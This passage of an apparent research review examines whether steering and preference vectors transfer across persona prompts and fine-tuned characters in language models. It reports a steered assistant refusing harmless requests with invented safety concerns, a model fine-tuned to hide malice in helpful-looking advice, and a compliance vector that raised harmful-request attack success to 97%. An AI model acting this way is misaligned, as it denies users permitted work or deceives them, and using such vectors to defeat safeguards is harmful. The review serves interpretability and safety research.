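Subtracting the rate before training from the rate after it can mislead when the rate has little room to move. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, which raised acceptance from 0% to 100%. Under a prompt that ordered it to accept everything, the rate rose by 23.9 points, from 76.1% to 100%. Under a safety prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, the rate rose by 26.2 points, from 0%. The two gains are nearly equal, but the first was the largest possible,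 while the second was just over a quarter of the possible increase. A rate can also start too low to fall. In one steering test in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the unsteered model never gave the truthful answer that the researchers were counting, so they could have detected only an increase.

Test contexts with middling rates avoid most of this. It also helps to convert the rates to a scale on which changes near 0% and 100% count for more. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used the probit scale to compare rates across subjects. This scale applies the inverse of Φ, the function that turned utility gaps into choice probabilities in the Thurstonian model. In the earlier example where an edit carried over fully to the cynic, the assistant's choice of the spreadsheet over the review rose from 88% to 99%, while the cynic's choice of the review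 fell from 79% to 42%. In percentage points, the cynic seems to have changed over three times as much. On the probit scale, both changed by one unit, which is how much the edit had lowered the review's utility.

Once the rate reaches 100%, no scale can recover the size of the change. Mukherjee and colleagues adjust the counts slightly so that 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5%, which is finite on the probit scale, but the true value could be much higher. They also compare training methods at equal rates of the behaviour in the edit context, because a method that teaches the behaviour only weakly may appear to limit its spread.

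### Obedience and damage

Steering might make a model follow its persona prompt more closely instead of making the steered option more attractive, but two results from Gilg and colleagues count against this. If it were true, steering the evil persona should push it towards harmful tasks whichever task receives the vector. Instead, the evil persona picked the steered task even when that task was harmless. Steering also still worked when the persona prompt was moved to an earlier turn of the conversation. It raised the probability of picking the steered task from about 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt came right before the choice.

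Following instructions can also hide transfer. The model that accepted only 26.2% of harmful requests under the safety prompt may have had a stronger tendency to accept them that the prompt suppressed. Results are easier to interpret when prompts neither request nor forbid the behaviour.

An edit may also damage the model in a way that looks like transfer. Suppose steering garbles the invented cynic so badly that it picks tasks at random. It would then choose the review over the spreadsheet 50% of the time instead of 79%. Full transfer would lower the rate to 42%, so the damage would look like more than three-quarters of full transfer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to steer which of two conflicting instructions a model followed. One setting scored 0.276, but 98.3% of its outputs were the same text repeated in a loop. Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two numbers, and at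 one strength 106 of 216 answers to one group of prompts broke that format, so they also analysed the well-formed answers separately.

Researchers can check for damage in several ways. They can have a judge model rate the text's coherence and discard settings that score below a threshold. They can also add a random vector of the same size to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In Gilg and colleagues' choice tests, the random vector had no effect. Subtracting the original vector should reverse a real effect, whereas damage moves choices towards chance whether the vector is added or subtracted. For fine-tuned models, researchers can use an unrelated test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained a model that gave harmful answers to some questions about the sea, and confirmed that its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,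 matched the original model's.

### Familiar test prompts and misleading averages

An edit may seem to transfer because the test prompts are too similar to those used to make it. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 traits of writing style from answers to short general questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking. They chose the steering strengths using the same kind of question, then applied the vectors to two models writing summaries and emails. Many traits were weaker on these new tasks. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while a tweet-like style became stronger. The tests covered style rather than preference, but they show that an edit's effect can change considerably on a new task.

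Holding out whole topics is a stricter test than holding out random examples. Gilg and colleagues removed their probe's direction from Gemma's activations and trained a second probe on what remained. The second probe predicted utilities almost as well as the first on new tasks from familiar topics, but its accuracy collapsed on topics left out of its training. A random split would have missed that difference. Their steering test was less cleanly separated from the data used to set it up, since 38 of its 150 pairs included a task they had already used to choose the layer. They also settled the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, and they call that range exploratory.

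New prompts can also be too unlike the training prompts to reveal a problem. A behaviour that seems to have disappeared may return when a prompt contains cues from the training data, so a thorough test needs prompts both like and unlike those used in training.

Reporting only the average can mislead, even when the tests are well chosen. If an edit raises the score by 80 points in its own context and in three test contexts but has no effect in a fourth, average transfer is 75%, which hides the complete failure in the fourth. If an edit raises the score by 20 points in one persona and lowers it by 20 in another, the average change is zero, although the edit affected both. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which steering worked on average but had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts.

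The same can happen within a single context. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat in the training data and measured harmful answers under a prompt that resembled the code. The average rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code. But on a question that offered the model one wish, the rate fell at some higher shares, and the dip remained when the researchers trained six models at each of the key mixtures. To catch such cases, researchers need to publish the whole grid, including results for individual questions, and do enough repeated runs to distinguish a failed edit from noise.

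## Does steering found in the default assistant change the choices of other personas?

In Gemma 3 27B, steering found in the default assistant carries over almost completely to other personas. In the most direct test so far, Gilg and colleagues took a preference vector from the model playing the default assistant and used it to steer six other personas. Each persona then usually chose whichever task the researchers had applied the vector to. Even an evil persona did so, though its ranking of tasks is slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's. The vector is much better at changing the other personas' choices than at predicting their preferences. In a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, steering hardly changed even the default assistant's choices.

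### Finding the vector

The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections: questions users had asked ChatGPT, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that set one value against another. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each persona.

To find the vector, they showed the model each task alone and recorded its activations at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. At that point the model has read the whole task but has not begun to answer. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the assistant's utilities from these activations, used 1,000 more to decide how strongly to penalise large weights, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. Gilg, posting on a forum as gilg_oscar, stressed that each prompt contains only one task, so the probe's score can't simply reflect the result of a comparison between two.

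The probe's predictions on new tasks correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

A probe could reach such figures by recognising subjects. Gemma likes mathematics, so a detector for mathematics would predict many of its choices without measuring how much it favours anything. To test for this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text-embedding model, which encodes what a text is about. The probe on the chat model's own activations did better. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg's earlier write-up of the project, reports a larger gap with a smaller embedding model. On topics left out of training, the embedding probe reached 0.35 and the chat model's probe 0.82. A probe on Gemma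 before chat training reached 0.63, so the model already contains much of the information before it is trained as an assistant.

A harder test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. With prompts such as "You adore cheese", the change in a cheese task's probe score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose it. Gilg and colleagues also wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence, saying that the character liked or disliked something. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the probe ranked the task that matched the altered sentence first out of 50. If the probe only recognised subjects, its scores should not have changed, because the tasks stayed the same.

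They found a larger shift with the evil persona. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, wrote a compliant answer to each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end of the answer. The harmless requests scored an average of 4.52 higher than the harmful ones under the default assistant, but the harmful requests scored 1.15 higher under the evil persona. With the text-embedding probe, the harmless requests still scored higher under the evil persona, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

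That reversal occurred only on Gemma, at the end of a written answer. The gap narrowed without changing sign on Qwen, and on Gemma at the end of the user's message. A model choosing between tasks has not yet written an answer, which makes the reversal weaker evidence about choices.

### Predicting what other personas prefer

The six other personas have strong preferences. Aura is an AI that believes it has experiences and dislikes being treated as a tool. The mathematician wants problems with definite answers, the strategist wants influence, the contrarian wants whatever nobody expects, and the slacker wants whatever takes the least effort. The evil persona, Damien Kross, enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

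When the researchers applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activations under these personas, its predictions beat a baseline based only on similarity to the assistant for every persona, even the evil one (0.243 against −0.146). Probes trained on the other personas also beat the baseline. So when Gemma changes persona, its activations along the vector shift at least partly towards the new persona's preferences.

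The shift is incomplete, because each probe stays biased towards the persona it was trained on. In the 30 pairs of personas that don't include the assistant, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona Gemma was playing, and 0.67 with those of the persona used to train the probe. These averages suggest that a probe trained on the mathematician and applied while Gemma plays the slacker would rank options more like the mathematician than the slacker.

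The researchers also checked whether the predictions leaned towards the default assistant whichever persona had supplied the training data. This lean was much weaker, at 0.375. After allowing for the two personas in each pair, the predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the assistant's. If a single agent with its own goals plays every character, an idea known as the masked shoggoth, it might pull all the probes in a common direction. The researchers found no clear sign of this. That is only modest evidence against the idea, because a hidden agent's preferences need not resemble those of any of the seven personas, and a linear probe might miss them.

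The seven personas' probes also point in different directions. The cosine similarity between two probes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, averaged 0.09 and never exceeded 0.31. The study's "preference vector" is therefore the vector that best fits the assistant. The low similarity doesn't prove that the personas represent their preferences separately, because probes with very different weights can still make similar predictions.

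Training on tasks from four personas instead of one, with the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, raised the average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports the same two figures for an earlier set of personas (the default assistant, a Midwestern pragmatist, an aesthete, a villain and a sadist), so they probably describe that set rather than the later one.

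The sadist in the earlier study was also called Damien Kross, but the assistant's probe failed to predict his utilities, with a correlation of −0.16. A probe trained on the villain predicted them with a correlation of 0.68. Between the two studies, Gilg changed the tasks and the layer and token at which the probe reads, and it isn't clear which change raised the correlation for the assistant's probe from −0.16 to 0.243. The villain's result is good evidence that personas share something, but the assistant's transfer to the evil persona, the later study's most striking case, seems to depend on details of the method.

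### Steering what other personas choose

Gilg and colleagues tested steering on 150 pairs of tasks, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks, and showed each pair in both orders. They used the vector from a probe trained at layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers, adding it to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. The strongest steering they report was 6% of the average size of the activations.

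The default assistant chose the task that received the addition about 99% of the time, and the six other personas did so about 95% of the time on average. The researchers describe this as a swing from 5% to 95%, and the swing ranged from 81 to 96 points across personas.

The 5% is how often a persona chose a task when the vector was subtracted from it and added to the competing task. Choosing one task means rejecting the other, so the two rates add up to 100%, and the average rate without steering is 50%. Steering therefore shifts the rate by about 45 points in either direction. The rates exclude answers that made no clear choice, which were roughly a tenth of the total when the researchers steered the default assistant.

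Steering only one of the two tasks shifted choices about half as much as steering both. When the default assistant chose between two harmless tasks, subtracting the vector from one could make the model avoid that task entirely, while adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose the task. The researchers suggest that the assistant already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise them. The evil persona's results fit this explanation, since it values harmless tasks less and chose one more than 70% of the time when the vector was added to it.

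Steering had a much weaker effect in the earlier write-up, moving choices by about 17 points even though Gilg had selected pairs on which the model was undecided. The steering vector came from layer 31. The later study found that steering works best between layers 17 and 26 and stops working beyond layer 35, so the first attempt probably intervened too late.

### How the push becomes a choice

The researchers traced what happens after layer 26 by copying activations between prompts. They showed the model a pair of tasks in the order A–B and again in the order B–A, then copied the activations at the end-of-turn token from the second run into the first run. If those activations hold the model's decision, the model should pick the other task in the first run.

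It did so in 57% of 9,611 cases when the researchers pasted the activations at every layer. When they pasted them one layer at a time, the effect began around layer 25, stayed above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and disappeared at layer 35. This suggests that Gemma evaluates each task at that task's own tokens in the middle layers, gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, and has read it from there by layer 35.

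The stored decision seems to consist mostly of which task the model favoured, and partly of where that task stood in the prompt. In a smaller set of prompts, pasting the activations switched the choice 84% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, because the activations could then convey only a position, such as "the second task". Renaming the options from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered the rate only to 75%.

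A sequence like this could explain why the vector controls the evil persona's choices so well while accounting for only about 6% of the variation in its utilities. The personas may form their preferences in partly separate ways, then use a common step that selects the task with the strongest signal. Steering that signal would determine every persona's choice, whatever it had preferred. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, we can't infer much from near-total control about how much of their preferences the personas share.

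The term "preference vector" also refers to several vectors. The predictions across personas come from a probe at layer 32, the steered choices from one at layer 23, and the open-ended text from one at layer 25. The researchers treat these as versions of a single direction, but they found that the direction becomes stable only from about layer 26 and that probes from the early layers are nearly perpendicular to the late ones. The vector that best predicts the evil persona's preferences may therefore differ somewhat from the one that steers its choices.

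### Control over a marked option

Steering only makes the evil persona pick whichever task the researchers have marked, harmful or harmless. The vector does not single out harm, mathematics or poetry, and once the researchers stop adding it, the persona chooses as before. A successful goal edit would change how the persona ranks tasks, including tasks nobody had marked.

An operator could try to turn this control into a standing edit by using a detector to find the harmful tasks in each prompt and subtracting the vector from their tokens. The edit's success in a new context would depend on the detector as well as the vector, since the detector might miss a harmful task when the model plays another character. Gilg and colleagues did not build such a system.

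Deleting the vector barely affected Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues removed the component along the vector from every token's activations, and Gemma still made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, even when they did this at layer 23. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. The researchers conclude that the model computes its choices across many directions and can do without this one. They also allow that any single direction among 5,376 may be too small to matter, although the effect of the random deletions counts against that.

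At least one other direction predicts the personas' utilities almost as well as the vector does. On about twenty persona prompts, the original probe had a median correlation of 0.58 with those utilities, and a second probe, trained after the vector's direction was removed, had 0.55. A third probe worked for personas with positive interests but did badly on prompts that reversed the model's usual preferences, with a correlation of 0.16. A developer can override a choice by pushing along the vector, but removing the vector leaves the preferences in place.

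In open-ended text there is no pair of options to mark, and the effect of steering depends on which persona is speaking. The vector that made the evil persona more evil changed the default assistant in other ways. Subtracting the vector made the assistant refuse harmless requests and cite invented safety concerns. Adding it made the assistant voice preferences of its own and turn down some work as beneath it, though it could also make the assistant comply more with harmful requests. The assistant's rating of its own willingness, on a scale from 1 to 10, went from 0 to 12.

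Some of the rise in the evil persona's evilness may come from the model accepting a role that it had been refusing. In one pair of sample answers, the model was asked what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, it declined to play the sadist and recommended empathy. With the vector added, it answered in character and expressed delight in betrayal and suffering. Whatever the cause, a developer who found this vector in the default assistant and strengthened it to make the model more eager to help could also make the model crueller when a user prompts it to play a cruel character.

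### Is the vector a measure of obedience?

The vector might represent how closely the model follows its persona prompt rather than how much an option appeals to the model. This is plausible because the prompts nearly spell out the rankings. The slacker's prompt describes simple factual questions as perfect and lists multi-step proofs among the things to dread, so a model could make the slacker's choices just by following instructions.

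Gilg and colleagues answer the simplest form of the objection with two results. The evil persona picks marked tasks that its prompt tells it to despise, and steering still works when the prompt is in an earlier turn. Gilg and colleagues also make four other arguments, which vary in strength.

With the conflicting prompts about cheese and mathematics, the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at 0.88, so the score follows the prompts' net effect on those choices. But a probe that measured how well a task fits the instructions, by adding up the matches and mismatches, could give a similar result.

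Another reason to doubt the obedience explanation is that the researchers trained the probe on the default assistant, which had no persona prompt to obey. They grant that this makes the explanation less likely but is not evidence against it, because a compliance feature could still happen to correlate with the assistant's preferences.

They also point to how the default assistant responds to open-ended steering. It has no persona prompt either, yet the vector changes its behaviour a great deal. At both extremes it does less of what the user asked, whereas a vector that controlled obedience should have made it more compliant at one of them. The remaining argument comes from models with a character trained into their weights. The assistant's probe predicted the preferences of several such models when no persona prompt was present, which prompt obedience can't explain. Nobody steered those models,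 so this result concerns only prediction.

Together these arguments make obedience to the persona prompt an unlikely explanation, but a related one remains possible. The choice prompt instructs the model to pick a task and do it, so a vector that represented "this is the one to do", or that only made a stretch of text stand out, would steer every persona in the way the researchers observed. They acknowledge that their evidence does not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how much a task stands out.

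That alternative doesn't easily explain some of the probe's readings. The probe scored true statements above false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen, and a true statement is no more of an instruction than a false one. When a prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to −1.84. But the text-embedding probe's gap also reversed when a prompt told the model to lie, so the reversal is weaker evidence against the alternative than the original gap.

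Researchers could change the steering test to ask each persona which of two tasks it would rather skip. The personas should skip the marked task less often if the vector makes it more appealing, and more often if the vector only singles it out for selection.

### Personas trained into the weights

The results so far are for personas created by a prompt, without changing the model's weights. The study also tested characters trained into the weights by fine-tuning, and found one positive result and one close to zero.

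The positive result comes from eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Other researchers had fine-tuned each version to have a particular character, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and then merges them into the model. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the ordinary Llama model and applied it to all eleven versions, and it beat the baseline on each. One version had learned to hide malice in advice that looked helpful. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's and 0.25 with the probe's predictions.

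The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers tried five layers and used the best one for each character, which they couldn't do for the baseline. In a comment that appears to describe early results on the same models, gilg_oscar reported that the probes consistently beat the baseline but worked less well for characters further from the assistant.

The near-zero result comes from Qwen 3.5 122B, which the researchers fine-tuned into a sadist on 1,485 examples. Half were written by a sadistic character and half contained bad medical or financial advice. Only half of the sadistic examples included a persona prompt, so that the character would not depend on the prompt. The model then picked the harmful task 78% of the time and refused 4% of the time. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic stayed within about a point of the original's, so the training had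 not noticeably damaged it.

The default assistant's probe scored −0.10 when predicting the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist scored 0.05 when predicting the assistant's. In their own contexts, the assistant's probe scored 0.94 and the sadist's 0.71. Gilg and colleagues call this a clear negative result and contrast it with the 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted personas. They suggest that the fine-tuning gave the model preferences at least partly distinct from the assistant's, which would mean it did more than reweight the same direction.

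The contrast is less clear than it looks from those figures. The range of 0.4 to 0.7 comes from Gemma and covers mostly milder characters. Gemma's evil persona, the closest match to the sadist, is at 0.24. The researchers also argue that transfer should be judged against the correlation between the two personas' utilities, but they don't report that correlation for the sadist. The sadist's ranking of topics was roughly the reverse of the assistant's, so this baseline could be well below −0.10, in which case the probe would have beaten it here too.

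| Model | Persona | Correlation between its utilities and the assistant's | Correlation between the assistant probe's predictions and its utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Evil, by prompt | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden malice, by fine-tuning | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Sadist, by fine-tuning | Not given | −0.10 |

The researchers measured the sadist's preferences and activations with the sadist prompt in place, so it isn't purely a trained-in persona. It also differs from the Llama characters in model size and design, training method and how extreme the character is, any of which could explain the different results. The researchers didn't test whether steering control carries over to trained-in personas. A fairer comparison would create the same character in one model, once by prompt and once by fine-tuning, then report the baseline for both versions and steer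 both.

### The missing effect on Qwen

The failure to steer Qwen also limits the findings. In the pilot, which covered six layers and ten pairs of tasks, steering moved the choices by −5 to +6 points. At the layer where the probe predicted best, the researchers then raised the steering strength to as much as twice the average size of the activations. The swing stayed between 5 and 17 points and did not grow steadily with the strength.

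The researchers ran this pilot on the default assistant, where the vector had no substantial control, so it doesn't show that control fails to transfer between personas in Qwen. They note that adding a single vector tends to have less effect in mixture-of-experts models like Qwen, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network.

The choice of layers may also have mattered. Steering worked best in Gemma between layers 17 and 26, about 27% to 42% of the way through the network. The pilot tested six layers in Qwen, at 25%, 50% and four later points, so it skipped nearly all of the corresponding range. In Gemma, the effect doesn't disappear until a little past the halfway point, which makes it less likely that the pilot missed a strong effect between the tested layers in Qwen, but ten pairs and six layers aren't enough to rule one out.

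Gilg and colleagues now interpret their results more cautiously. In the abstract listed by the ICML machine-learning conference, they call the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the revised abstract, they write that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The revision fits the evidence better, because each probe is strongly biased towards its own persona and the assistant's probe explains little of the evil persona's preferences.

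They also suggest that the sharing may depend on model size. A smaller model may have to represent the preferences of all its personas in the same part of its activations, while a larger one has room to separate them. If so, a vector found in the default assistant would steer other personas less reliably as models grew. The Qwen results are consistent with this, but they can't establish it because they come from a single large model with a different architecture.

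## Do value and trait vectors keep their meaning when the context changes?

The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found marks an option as the one to pick, whatever the option is. Value and trait vectors are more specific. A value vector represents a value such as security or tradition, and a trait vector represents a trait such as sarcasm or cruelty. If such a vector kept its meaning everywhere, a developer could find it once and use it in every context. In experiments so far, value vectors mostly keep working when the language or the kind of text changes. Most of the evidence that a vector's meaning shifts comes from experiments that change the role the model plays.

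### How researchers extract a vector

The usual method subtracts averages. Researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, record the model's activations on both, and take the difference between the two means:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{shown}} - \bar{h}_{\text{not shown}}$$

Steering with *v* should then strengthen the trait. *Persona vectors: monitoring and controlling character traits* (2025) describes an automated version that needs only a definition of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts this version to models without chat training. For each trait, the researchers use five pairs of opposing descriptions. In one pair, a man called Alex either wants to make others suffer or follows a strong ethical compass. They use 20 questions to extract the vector and 20 different ones to test it, and a judge model scores the answers.

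In that set-up, a description in the prompt produces the trait. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, also extracted vectors without such a description. They took 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots, let the model answer with an empty system prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers by whether they expressed a given value. They then averaged the activations over every token of each answer. On Qwen2.5 7B, steering with these vectors raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 2.43, compared with 0.13 for vectors taken from only the middle five tokens of each answer.

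### How the context gets into the vector

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups of responses, including those unrelated to the trait. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* when they asked GPT-4o for texts that did or didn't express the value "security". The texts that did often used words like "online", "digital" and "financial". Only three of each group's 25 most frequent content words appeared in both lists, so a vector built from these texts would partly represent computer security.

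To remedy this, they wrote the negative texts to match the positive ones, with the same scenario and sentence structure but the opposite value. The two groups then shared 17 of the 25 words, including "financial".

Matching removes only part of the problem. Suppose the activations in a context *c* are the sum of a general part *g<sub>c</sub>*, a part *s* that appears whenever the model shows the trait, and a part *i<sub>c</sub>* that appears only when it shows the trait in that context. If the researchers take the positive responses from context *c* and the negative ones from context *d*, they get

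$$v = (g_c - g_d) + s + i_c$$

Matched pairs come from the same context, so the first term cancels, but *i<sub>c</sub>* remains. If *s* has length 3, the context-specific parts each have length 4, and all are at right angles to one another, then vectors for the same trait from two contexts have a cosine similarity of 9/25, or 0.36. Whether the vector from one context works in the other depends on how much of the behaviour *s* alone produces.

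The default assistant is one such context, and it can affect a trait vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction, also called the Assistant Axis, that separates the default assistant from other characters. The traits "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other.

### Evidence that the meaning shifts

The most direct test is to extract a trait's vector again while the model plays a different persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper at the ICML conference, does this with personas set by a prompt. According to its abstract, a model encodes a trait such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and the pattern is consistent across traits. Vectors that differed more also differed in their steering effects and in how well they worked as probes. In the terms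 used above, *i<sub>c</sub>* is large enough to matter. The abstract gives no effect sizes, only the caution that vectors from the default assistant "may degrade" under other personas.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, although they studied factuality and ethics, not preferences. They trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers from false ones, using yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed conversations written in advance, as if Gemma had taken part in them, and applied the classifier again. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

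After these conversations, the classifier still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

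The classifier might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, which normally coincides with the truth. A short prompt saying it was "opposite day" reversed the first version's readings. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the classifier had to separate true from false under both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The readings still reversed after the conversations.

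The shift seems to depend on the role the model plays. When two models argued in a script about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written for the user had a much weaker effect. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and hardly present in the 4-billion version.

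The direction may have kept its meaning even though its scores reversed. It may always have represented "what this character would claim", which for the default assistant is usually the truth. The evil persona's reversed scores for harmful requests may have a similar explanation. A developer who assumed the direction represented truth would be misled whether or not its meaning had changed, but one who knew that it followed the character could still use it.

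Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the position just before the answer. Adding it to steer the model normally makes "Yes" more likely. It had much the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely. They can't link this reversal directly to the earlier readings, which came from a different position in the text. Still, the reversal shows that a vector can push the opposite way in a context where nobody tested it.

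### Evidence that the meaning holds

Value vectors keep more of their meaning when only the language changes. For *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values, such as harmony, integrity and the rule of law, each with one action that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it. They translated the dilemmas into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, and measured which action a model chose and how strongly it agreed with the value-aligned action. Vectors from the Chinese dilemmas improved steering in all five other languages.

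The size of the effect depended more on the model than on the language. In results for four of the languages, steering raised agreement by between 0.34 points (Qwen2.5 32B in Japanese) and 19.85 points (Mistral 7B in Chinese). Much of this spread arose because Qwen started at 91.78 in Japanese, which left less room for an increase than Mistral's 63.55 in Chinese. In the same four languages, steering also raised the rate at which Qwen3 8B actually made value-aligned choices by 5.57 to 9.29 points.

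The translated dilemmas keep the same situation and conflict, so translation is a fairly small change of context. The rejected action also usually puts short-term or personal gain ahead of the value, so a vector for "the unselfish option" could pass the test in every language without representing harmony or integrity in particular.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of text. They tested seven models, each before and after instruction training. They built vectors for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) from short descriptions of wrongdoing, then applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The models' activations on the posts separated along the vectors in line with the human labels, so the vectors still predicted moral concerns in everyday writing. Yu and colleagues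 also steered the models and found predictable shifts in their moral judgements, which are closer to questionnaire answers than to choices between tasks.

Instructions that oppose the edit are a harder test. Jin and colleagues report that their method maintains a target value even when the prompt contains arguments against it. In their main tests, the model had to choose between actions in 100 open-ended scenarios for each of ten values, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer put the value first.

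Part of this robustness comes from how they set the strength of the push. Most steering adds the same amount each time. Jin and colleagues train a linear classifier that scores an activation *h* as *w·h* + *b*, with higher scores meaning that the value is more likely to be present. When a separate detector finds that the prompt concerns the value and the classifier's probability is below a target *P*<sub>0</sub>, they add the smallest push that reaches the target:

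$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w\cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose the target is 90%, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2, and *w* has length 1. A neutral prompt that scores 1.2 needs a push of 1, while an opposing prompt that lowers the score to −1.8 gets a push of 4. Because the method pushes harder under the opposing prompt, its success doesn't show that a fixed push would have worked. The method also requires the classifier to measure the value correctly under the new prompt, a condition that failed for factuality in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations.

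### Values with and without a prompt

A model may express a value because training gave it that tendency, or because a prompt tells it to. Han and colleagues extracted a separate vector for each case, for each of the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's widely used psychological theory of basic human values. For the prompted vectors, they used system prompts such as one telling the model that it values stimulation, meaning excitement, novelty and challenge.

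The two vectors for the same value overlap, but each has a part that the other lacks. Han and colleagues isolated these parts by subtracting from each vector its component along the other, then steered with what remained. They used vectors extracted in English and tested them in five languages.

| Vector used for steering on Qwen2.5 7B | Change on six-point questionnaire | Change in free answers, scored out of 10 |
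|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

When the overlap between the two vectors is removed, the prompted vector keeps most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the unprompted vector loses most of its effect. In free answers, what remains of each vector has about the same effect. The prompted vector's advantage therefore depends on the test format, and a study that used only the questionnaire would have overstated it.

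The vectors also affected behaviour beyond questionnaires. In dilemmas that set two values against each other, both vectors strengthened the target value, according to a judge model that compared steered with unsteered answers. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-adventure games, steering towards power made the model seek power more and break more ethical rules, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. This is some of the better evidence that a value vector from ordinary chat can influence choices in another task.

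To see what prompting adds, Han and colleagues then subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values. The differences pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. The mean of these differences seems to represent compliance with instructions in general. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B, alongside a system prompt that encouraged the model to answer harmful requests, raised the success rate of such attacks from 13.3% to 97.2% on one standard set and from 23.8% to 90.4% on another. It also helped a model follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, which are unrelated to values.

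The choice of vector therefore matters when editing a goal. Subtracting the unprompted vector for power should weaken the part it shares with the prompted vector, but the rest of the prompted vector could still produce power-seeking when a user asks for it. Adding the prompted vector for benevolence might make the model kinder and also more willing to obey a harmful prompt. Han and colleagues didn't test either edit, so these are predictions from their results. An edit along the shared part has the best chance of affecting both prompted and unprompted expression.

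### Equal success on the target, different effects on other values

In Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values to compare two families of steering methods. One derives vectors from the activations on contrasting answers, for example by subtracting their means. The other searches for a vector that makes the desired output more likely.

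Both families of methods steered the target value about equally well, but only the first reproduced the circle. On Qwen3.5 9B before instruction training, the rank correlation between the vectors' angles to one another and the angles in the theory was 0.46 for subtracted means, 0.51 for the best related method, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the three methods that optimise the output. After instruction training, the first two correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33, and the others stayed near zero.

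The methods that reproduced the circle also had more orderly side effects, tending to strengthen values compatible with the target and weaken opposing ones. So two edits can pass the same test of how much a model values security, but leave it with different attitudes to tradition or stimulation. A developer may want to change one value without affecting its neighbours, so matching the human pattern isn't always an advantage.

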